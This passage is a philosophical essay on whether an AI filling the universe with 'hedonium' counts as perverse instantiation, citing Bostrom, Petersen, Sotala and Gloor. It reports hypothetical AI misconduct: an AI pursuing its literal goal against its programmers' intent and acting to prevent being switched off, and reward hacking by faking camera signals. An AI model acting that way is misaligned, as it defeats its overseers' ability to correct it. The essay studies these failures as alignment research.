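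The gamble loses its appeal if value is bounded, meaning that it levels off toward a maximum. However, most bounded views are nearly as demanding as linear ones. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilizations, humanity can affect only a tiny part of the total. Over such a small range, the curve is almost a straight line, so the view is linear in practice.

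If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, a modest civilization could come close to it, and people with different ideals could share the universe without much loss. A hedonist with this view might be nearly satisfied with a few galaxies of hedonium and leave the rest to others. The result also depends on how the view combines good and bad. Suppose it gives each a separate limit of the same size, and one star system of happy people gets halfway to the upper limit. One star system of misery would then get halfway to the lower limit. If humanity settled all 10²² stars within reach and only one part in 10²² went wrong, the bad part would cancel at least half of the greatest possible good. A builder with this view would have to worry more about preventing a single star's worth of dolorium than about creating most of the hedonium.

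The dolorium would make almost no difference if the view instead subtracted the bad from the good before applying the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this version because of its results when good and bad are nearly equal. A million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, would be no better than extinction. Adding one happy civilization around a single star would then make the whole count as mostly great.

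## Is hedonium a perverse instantiation or a faithful consequence?

Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* quotes Bostrom's definition of perverse instantiation. An AI perversely instantiates its goal if it achieves the goal as written, but in a way that violates what the programmers intended when they set it. By this definition, whether hedonium is perverse depends on what the programmers intended, so the same outcome could be a failure for one team and a success for another.

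### From smiles to electrodes

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies summarizes Bostrom's examples of perverse instantiation. Programmers tell an AI to make people smile, expecting it to tell jokes, but it paralyzes everyone's face into a permanent grin. If they forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead of smiles, it implants electrodes in people's pleasure centers and leaves them switched on.

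*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints a passage about an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers, shows a delightful personality and makes money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes would please the sponsor more reliably. The sponsor may not want to end up as "a grinning idiot", and the AI may understand this perfectly well. But Bostrom argues that its goal is to make the sponsor happy, not to do what the programmers meant, so it cares what they meant only when that helps it reach its goal, for instance by helping it stop them from switching it off too soon.

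The paralyzed faces give the programmers nothing they wanted. People like to see smiles because smiles usually show that someone is in a good mood, and these don't. The electrodes may give people real pleasure, if they cause "liking" and not just "wanting", but nobody agreed to have them. Hedonium, if it feels anything, also provides pleasure, and a builder could make it from an asteroid without operating on anyone. A convinced hedonist could say that hedonium was exactly what she had asked for, but it is hard to imagine anyone saying that about the paralyzed faces.

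### Unintended or only unexpected

Wolf-Brenner thinks Bostrom's definition of perverse instantiation is vague because the word "intention" is vague. If you ask a friend for a sandwich and he makes one with ham, not knowing you are a vegetarian, he has hardly violated your intentions, since you just didn't tell him enough.

An agent can carry out a clear request in a way its designers didn't expect. An agent that can take three different actions in a maze, up to ten in a row, has 88,572 possible sequences to choose from, and its designers will have thought of very few of them. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, it estimated that a human player would make its 37th move in the second game one time in 10,000. Its designers didn't expect the move, but it served their purpose of winning at Go by the rules.

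Hedonium surprises most people who hear of it, but a surprising result isn't necessarily perverse. AlphaGo's move counts as a success because everyone agrees on what winning at Go means, but there is less agreement about what someone who asks for pleasure is trying to achieve.

*Superintelligence 12*, a page from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares two faults in a satellite navigation device. A device given the wrong address guides you efficiently to the wrong place, while one that is wired wrongly probably doesn't work at all. An AI that fills the universe with hedonium resembles the device with the wrong address, because it pursues its goal very competently. We still have to find out whether that goal was wrong and, if so, how the AI came to have it.

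### Four diagnoses

| Diagnosis | What happened | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Misstated value | Whoever set the goal never valued pleasure alone | They still object when they are certain that hedonium feels pleasure and that nobody loses anything by it |
| Lossy translation | The move to a new world model dropped something they valued | The translated value also gives wrong answers about ordinary lives |
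| Exploited error | φ is right about familiar cases but wrong about a strange one, which the maximizer found | They stop objecting once they are certain that hedonium feels pleasure |
| Faithful result | Nothing went wrong, but the value was less attractive than it looked | They still value only pleasure, and don't regard their remaining reluctance as a reason |

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, attribute hedonium to a misstated value. They imagine giving a moral theory to an all-powerful genie, which then enforces it to the letter throughout the universe. If we choose hedonistic utilitarianism, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. They infer from our dislike of this result that pleasure isn't the only thing we value.

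The inference is too quick. We might dislike the result because we doubt that such a small mind feels anything, or because the genie would use us as raw material. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Very few men noticed, and the rest readily explained their choice. Some said they liked the woman's smile, although the woman they had actually chosen looked solemn. We may be no better at explaining why we dislike hedonium, so our dislike supports this diagnosis only if it persists when the other reasons are absent.

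A lossy translation is often easier to detect than an exploited error. Suppose a mother cares more about her children's contentment than about their excitement, and a neuroscientist gives her a single scale of reward activity that treats the two alike. If she follows it, she will take the children to the fairground too often and will soon notice that something is missing. But if the scale leaves out something that every familiar pleasure has, such as belonging to somebody's life, ordinary choices won't reveal the loss, and the lossy translation will be hard to tell apart from an exploited error.

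Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate the third diagnosis with a well-known, possibly apocryphal story about an army that trained a neural network to recognize tanks in a forest. The network did well on unseen photographs from the original set but failed on a new set. Someone eventually noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. A maximizer would make this kind of mistake much worse. If it used the network to count "tanks" and maximized that count, it wouldn't need to build any, because photographs of an empty forest in sunshine would count as tanks.

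More than one diagnosis can be right at once. For example, a programmer might give the AI "pleasure" as its only goal when he also cares about many other things, and the AI might then build circuits that feel nothing.

### The same universe for three agents

A convinced hedonist has thought about friendship and knowledge and still believes that they matter only for the pleasure they bring. If hedonium feels pleasure, it is a faithful consequence of her value, and it isn't a perverse instantiation by Bostrom's definition because it doesn't violate her intentions. If it feels nothing, the AI has exploited an error, and she has more reason to complain than anyone because pleasure was all she valued for its own sake. Her verdict therefore depends mostly on facts about consciousness. She may still shudder at the thought of hedonium, but that doesn't have to mean she objects to it, since people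 also shudder at surgery they are glad to have.

Another person says, "I want people to be happy." If Bostrom's programmer, who needs a utility function for happiness, settles on "maximize pleasure", he has dropped people from the goal before considering the physical basis of pleasure. A universe of pleasure circuits would then satisfy the utility function but not this person's wish, because it contains no people.

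"Happy" may not mean "pleased" either. Slate Star Codex's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) reports that which countries rank as happiest depends on the question asked. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people say how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people say how meaningful their lives are. A programmer who writes "pleasure" has chosen one of these meanings for the speaker.

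Hedonium would therefore almost certainly be a perverse instantiation of this person's goal, because he misstated what he values. Only unusual evidence would change that conclusion. He might say that he wants dogs to be happy too, and that by "people" he meant whoever can feel. We could then ask whether he would be just as glad if the same amount of pleasure occurred in circuits and there were no people or dogs. If he sincerely said yes, he would be closer to the hedonist than his words suggested.

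The third agent is a machine whose designers fitted φ only to human lives. It evaluates millions of people's lives correctly, then applies the same φ to a bare circuit. The machine is exploiting an error in φ only if there is a right answer about the circuit. There is presumably a fact about whether the circuit feels pleasure, and φ may get it wrong. But the designers may never have considered whether a pleasure that belongs to nobody's life should count. If their values don't imply an answer to that question, φ's output on it isn't an error, and hedonium neither fulfills nor violates their intentions.

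The designers could test this by fitting several translations to the same human lives and comparing what each implies about circuits. If the implications differ, the machine builds hedonium only because of an arbitrary choice among equally good translations. Agreement would be more reassuring, but the translations might all be wrong in the same way because they come from the same data.

### Does good prediction make a translation faithful?

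De Blanc's procedure chooses the translation that best lets each model reproduce the other's forecasts. Its advantage is that nobody has to define pleasure beforehand. But a translation can give accurate forecasts and still fail badly to preserve what matters, as a small example shows.

Suppose the old model has two hidden states, "pleased", worth 1, and "pained", worth −1. At each step, the current state continues with probability 0.9 and otherwise changes into the other. The subject shows no outward sign of either. The new model has two brain states, a and b, which behave in the same way. The forecasts match perfectly whether a translates to "pleased" and b to "pained" or the other way round. All four quantities that de Blanc minimizes are zero under both translations, but the agent will maximize pleasure under one and pain under the other.

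People aren't symmetrical in this way. They seek what they enjoy and avoid what hurts, so a translation that swapped pleasure and pain would predict their behavior badly. But a bare circuit doesn't seek or avoid anything, so it lacks the usual signs that the procedure would use to distinguish the two states.

De Blanc imagines a programmer specifying a utility function for one model, and a procedure then translating it into all the others before anyone turns the agent on. This would leave some time for checking, but the programmer would need to know which strange cases to check.

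### Does it help to agree about familiar cases?

A translation can agree with our judgments about the cases we understand and still not be faithful, as Slate Star Codex explains. A child learns the word "happy" from examples, such as a rich man with a loving family who is happy and a prisoner in chronic pain who is not. These examples don't settle whether happiness is a good opinion of one's life or a lot of positive emotion. Two people could learn slightly different concepts and agree on 99.9 percent of questions, without noticing the difference until someone asked whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

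More examples of the same kind don't help. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that she values all pleasure or only pleasure that belongs to a life. Every pleased creature she has met had a life, so both hypotheses fit every case equally well. After a billion more such cases, she should still think them equally likely.

The gap between the two concepts can also be much larger for hedonium than for countries. If two measures of happiness follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9, someone who is five standard deviations above average on one will typically be about 4.5 above average on the other. The most pleased person alive would therefore probably be very happy by other standards too. But the correlation describes people, and hedonium might have the highest possible score for pleasure and no friendship, knowledge or achievement. Slate Star Codex compares moral theories to train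 lines that share a track through San Francisco, where it doesn't matter which train a passenger is on, and then separate to end as far apart as Richmond and Warm Springs.

According to the essay, this is a problem only for people who think ethics is about working out our own idea of morality. Those who believe in independent moral facts can follow the facts. But even if it is a fact that pleasure is the only good, hedonists who believe in such facts still have to work out whether the circuits feel any.

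### Would the original valuer approve?

Muehlhauser and Helm suggest using the values people would have if they knew more and had more of the desires they want to have. For example, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, so she might not want it if she had the desires she prefers. By this criterion, hedonium is a faithful consequence of a goal if the person who set the goal would endorse hedonium after learning what it is, what it feels like and what it would replace.

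This criterion comes closest to what Bostrom means by violating someone's intentions, but it is hard to apply. Muehlhauser and Helm list several unsolved problems, including how to work out what people would want, whose values to use and whether different people would end up agreeing. Hedonium adds another, because full information about it might include knowing how it feels, and the only way to learn that may be to feel it. Someone with electrodes in his pleasure centers might well endorse them, but we would have little reason to trust his endorsement if the electrodes caused it. If we use only his earlier opinion, we rely on a judgment he made without knowing what the pleasure was like.

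Requiring endorsement also risks letting intuition overrule theory. Suppose a woman becomes a hedonist because the arguments persuade her, then is appalled to discover that hedonism favors hedonium. If hedonium is faithful to her value only when she endorses it, then it isn't faithful. But by that standard, no theory could have a faithful consequence that its holder disliked.

What the woman's value implied is a separate question from whether she still holds it. A man who promises any lottery winnings to a hospital and then wins ten million dollars may wish he had promised less, but his promise still implies that the hospital gets the money. The woman's reaction to hedonium is evidence about whether she still holds her value, and her earlier choices may show whether she ever did. If she often gave up pleasure to be honest, even when lying would have hurt nobody, she was probably never a hedonist.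 If she always chose whatever brought the most pleasure, she has probably changed her mind.

### What else did the speaker mean?

Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) offers a reason to think that a very intelligent machine would avoid perverse instantiations. Most goals are vague. An AI told to maximize paperclips has to know whether staples count, and whether something counts as a paperclip if it is 20 nanometers long, snaps when used, or exists only in a simulation. Showing the AI a paperclip and asking for "things like this" doesn't help unless it knows which similarities matter. The same questions arise about a pleasure that lasts a thousandth of a second, or that nobody remembers.

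Nobody could answer all such questions in advance, so the AI would have to learn its goal. This raises an old problem. If the AI learns by comparing its goal with some further standard, that standard seems to be its real goal, but without a standard, any change is arbitrary. Petersen's answer draws on specificationism, the view that we reason about our ends partly by making vague ones more precise. The standard is coherence, or fitting goals and beliefs together with as little conflict as possible, which is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

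A coherent machine must also cooperate with its own past and future versions. Petersen argues that there is no sharp boundary between a piece of software's earlier versions and the people who gave it its goal. The machine would therefore try to make its goal cohere with what its designers wanted, realize that they wanted paperclips for holding paper, and make useful ones.

Petersen doesn't discuss hedonium, but the argument extends to it easily. Most people who ask for more pleasure also want to stay alive, keep their friends and see their grandchildren grow up. If a machine interprets "pleasure" in light of these other wishes, it will try to produce the kind of pleasure that occurs in such lives. Most people would see pleasure that never improves anybody's day as rather like a paperclip that can never hold paper.

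This is also a reply to Bostrom, whose AI understands what we meant but pursues something else. According to Petersen, while a goal is still vague, the AI has nothing definite to pursue instead. But a goal that is vague in words can be exact in a machine. A program that assigns a number to every possible state already determines how 20-nanometer paperclips count, even if nobody ever thought about them. The agent with the translation map φ is in this position, so it might never notice anything that needed interpretation.

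Petersen admits an exception: if a goal is simple enough to specify exactly, such as making paperclips of a given alloy, shape and size, "we would still be in serious trouble". Someone who fully understood pleasure might be able to specify a pleasure circuit just as exactly, so scientific progress could weaken this protection.

Coherence wouldn't stop the convinced hedonist's machine from making hedonium either, at least if the machine considered only her goals, because all her other goals serve pleasure. Petersen expects the machine to consider everyone's goals, in which case other people's wishes might prevent hedonium. The hedonist could then fairly say that the machine was no longer faithful to her. Coherence also doesn't guarantee good values, since a tyrant might coherently want as much suffering as possible. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically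 be ethical at about 30 percent.

### Keeping several translations

If nobody can tell which translation is faithful, an agent might use several. Petersen makes a similar suggestion about rewards. An AI that gets a reward whenever its camera shows a pile of paperclips may learn to point the camera at a photograph of one, but several different signals would be harder to fake at once.

How the agent combines the translations matters. Suppose it has three that it considers equally likely. According to the first, any reward circuit can feel pleasure that counts. The second requires a whole brain, and the third requires a person with a life. The table gives illustrative values for spending all available resources on one option.

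| Option | Circuits count | Brains count | Only people count | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blissful brains in vats | 20 | 20 | 0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Bare circuits | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 333.3 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes the average builds only circuits, so keeping three translations doesn't change what it does. The agent with a thousand watts ignored its doubts for the same reason. An agent that judges each option by its lowest score builds only people. If circuits do count, a hedonist loses 99.9 percent of the pleasure she could have had by that choice.

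The agent could also divide its resources equally, using a third according to each translation. The total value would then be about 340 if circuits count, 7 if whole brains are necessary, and a third if only people count. In each case, that is at least a third of the greatest possible value. A hedonist who was unsure what can feel might accept this arrangement as insurance, but one who was sure that the circuits can feel would regard the other two thirds as almost entirely wasted.

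### Staying close to what people already value

Designers could instead forbid the agent to value anything very different from the lives they used to fit φ. The agent would then give a bare circuit no value until someone had stronger reason to trust the value φ assigns to it.

But the designers would have to specify which differences matter, and this is Petersen's problem of "things like this" again. A person with electrodes in her brain is physically very similar to a person without them. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an AI that uses what neuroscientists know about hedonic hotspots to add the greatest possible pleasure to one easily produced human experience, such as lying still on the ground. A rule about physical similarity wouldn't prevent this, because people lying on the ground have ordinary human bodies. A rule about similar lives might, but it would also prevent much improvement.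 Even people who aren't hedonists might regret ruling out every joy unlike those we already know, and a hedonist would have to give up hedonium no matter how strong the evidence that it was ecstatic.

A related safeguard is to copy good examples in full. A reader of Armstrong's post on hedonium argued that we don't need to understand something to point at it. If we reproduce a happy life and include everything that could plausibly matter, the copy should have whatever made the original good, even if we can't say what that was. An engineer who removes details to save resources might remove what made the life good.

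Copying a whole life is the most cautious approach, and it can improve with time. Engineers could remove one detail, ask the copy whether life was still as good, and restore the detail if the answer was no. This method stops working when the next thing to remove is the ability to answer, which happens long before the copy resembles a bare circuit. Copying a life also preserves its headaches along with its joys, unless someone decides that the headaches don't matter. And a life depends on its surroundings, so a complete copy might have to include a town. For the hedonist, all of this would mean less pleasure, since everything that turns out to be inessential uses resources that could have gone into more circuits.

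### Putting a limit on value

An agent whose utility function has an upper limit has less reason to take over the whole universe. If a billion galaxies of hedonium achieve 99 percent of the greatest possible value, an agent that could reach a hundred billion galaxies could leave 99 percent of them alone and lose at most 1 percent of the value.

The limit changes how much the agent builds, but not necessarily what it builds, because hedonium may still be the way to get near the maximum that uses the fewest resources. The limit also may not make the agent stop. In IEET's summary, Bostrom considers an AI that has to make between 800,000 and 1.5 million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it may go on making them, or build enormous computers to check for mistakes. Similarly, an agent that is only 99.9999 percent sure it has enough hedonium, and has no other use for the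 remaining galaxies, might use them to reduce the one-in-a-million doubt. Penalizing the agent for using resources would help, but someone would have to set the penalty high enough.

Bostrom suggests a compromise in which an AI turns nearly all of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, into hedonium but leaves the Milky Way for people and animals. He says he would be inclined to prefer this, and that the preference "is consistent with placing great weight on morality".

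Häggström objects in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* that the two plans differ only in what happens in the Milky Way, so the other galaxies are irrelevant to the choice. The preserve might support 10²⁴ thriving beings, while hedonium there might support 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, so choosing the preserve means giving up 10²¹ happier beings for each one in it. Häggström compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder on the grounds that seven billion other people are still alive.

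If value is a simple sum, as total hedonists believe, the objection is correct. The fraction matters only if value levels off, or if people may give their own interests some weight against morality, as Bostrom openly does. Häggström shares the preference for the preserve and isn't sure what he would do if the choice were his. That seems reasonable, but someone who insists on the preserve is either not a total hedonist or unwilling to do everything total hedonism requires.

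### When a near miss is worse than a wide one

Most of these safeguards protect against a universe without value. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, worry more about a universe full of suffering. They use Bostrom's term "flawed realization" for an outcome in which an AI's goal mostly resembles human values but has a flaw that drastically changes the result.

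An AI that learned its values from history might learn some cruel ones. In Victorian London, some people opposed giving women anesthetics in childbirth because they considered the risk of "improper" dreams more important than the pain. An AI that gave too much weight to values like these might deliberately leave people in pain. Sotala and Gloor think a small mistake in a plan for utopia could lead to much more suffering than a goal with no connection to human values.

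An attempt to build hedonium seems especially vulnerable to small mistakes. An AI that gets the design of its pleasure circuits slightly wrong might make circuits that crave something intensely and never enjoy it, whereas the same kind of mistake with paperclips would only produce bad paperclips. A mistake in the goal could be worse. Sotala and Gloor point out that if an AI maximizes some representation V of what people value, a small and perhaps accidental change could make it maximize −V. For a hedonistic AI, −V is pain minus pleasure, so it would use what it knew about making hedonium efficiently to make dolorium instead.

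As a safeguard, Yudkowsky proposed building an AI without the information it would need to identify outcomes worse than death, so that reversing its goal would not lead it to any of them. This may work for an AI with modest tasks, but it is a poor fit for hedonism. A hedonist wants the AI to avoid pain as well as produce pleasure, and the AI can't weigh the two if it can't recognize pain.

Another option is a fallback goal, a simpler and less ambitious one that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. If the fallback goal is to reduce suffering and there are several powerful AIs, the others could threaten to create suffering to make this one do what they want. An AI that maximizes pleasure minus pain would be open to the same threat even if nothing had gone wrong.

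A faithful hedonistic AI might also cause suffering on purpose. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses as many as 10¹⁴ potential lives. Suppose that the quickest robots to build for the task could feel pain, and that designing robots that couldn't would take an extra day. By that estimate, the delay would lose nearly 10¹⁹ lives, so a machine that simply added up pleasure and pain might well build the robots that suffer. A convinced hedonist couldn't call this a perverse instantiation, because she would have to make the same choice given those numbers.
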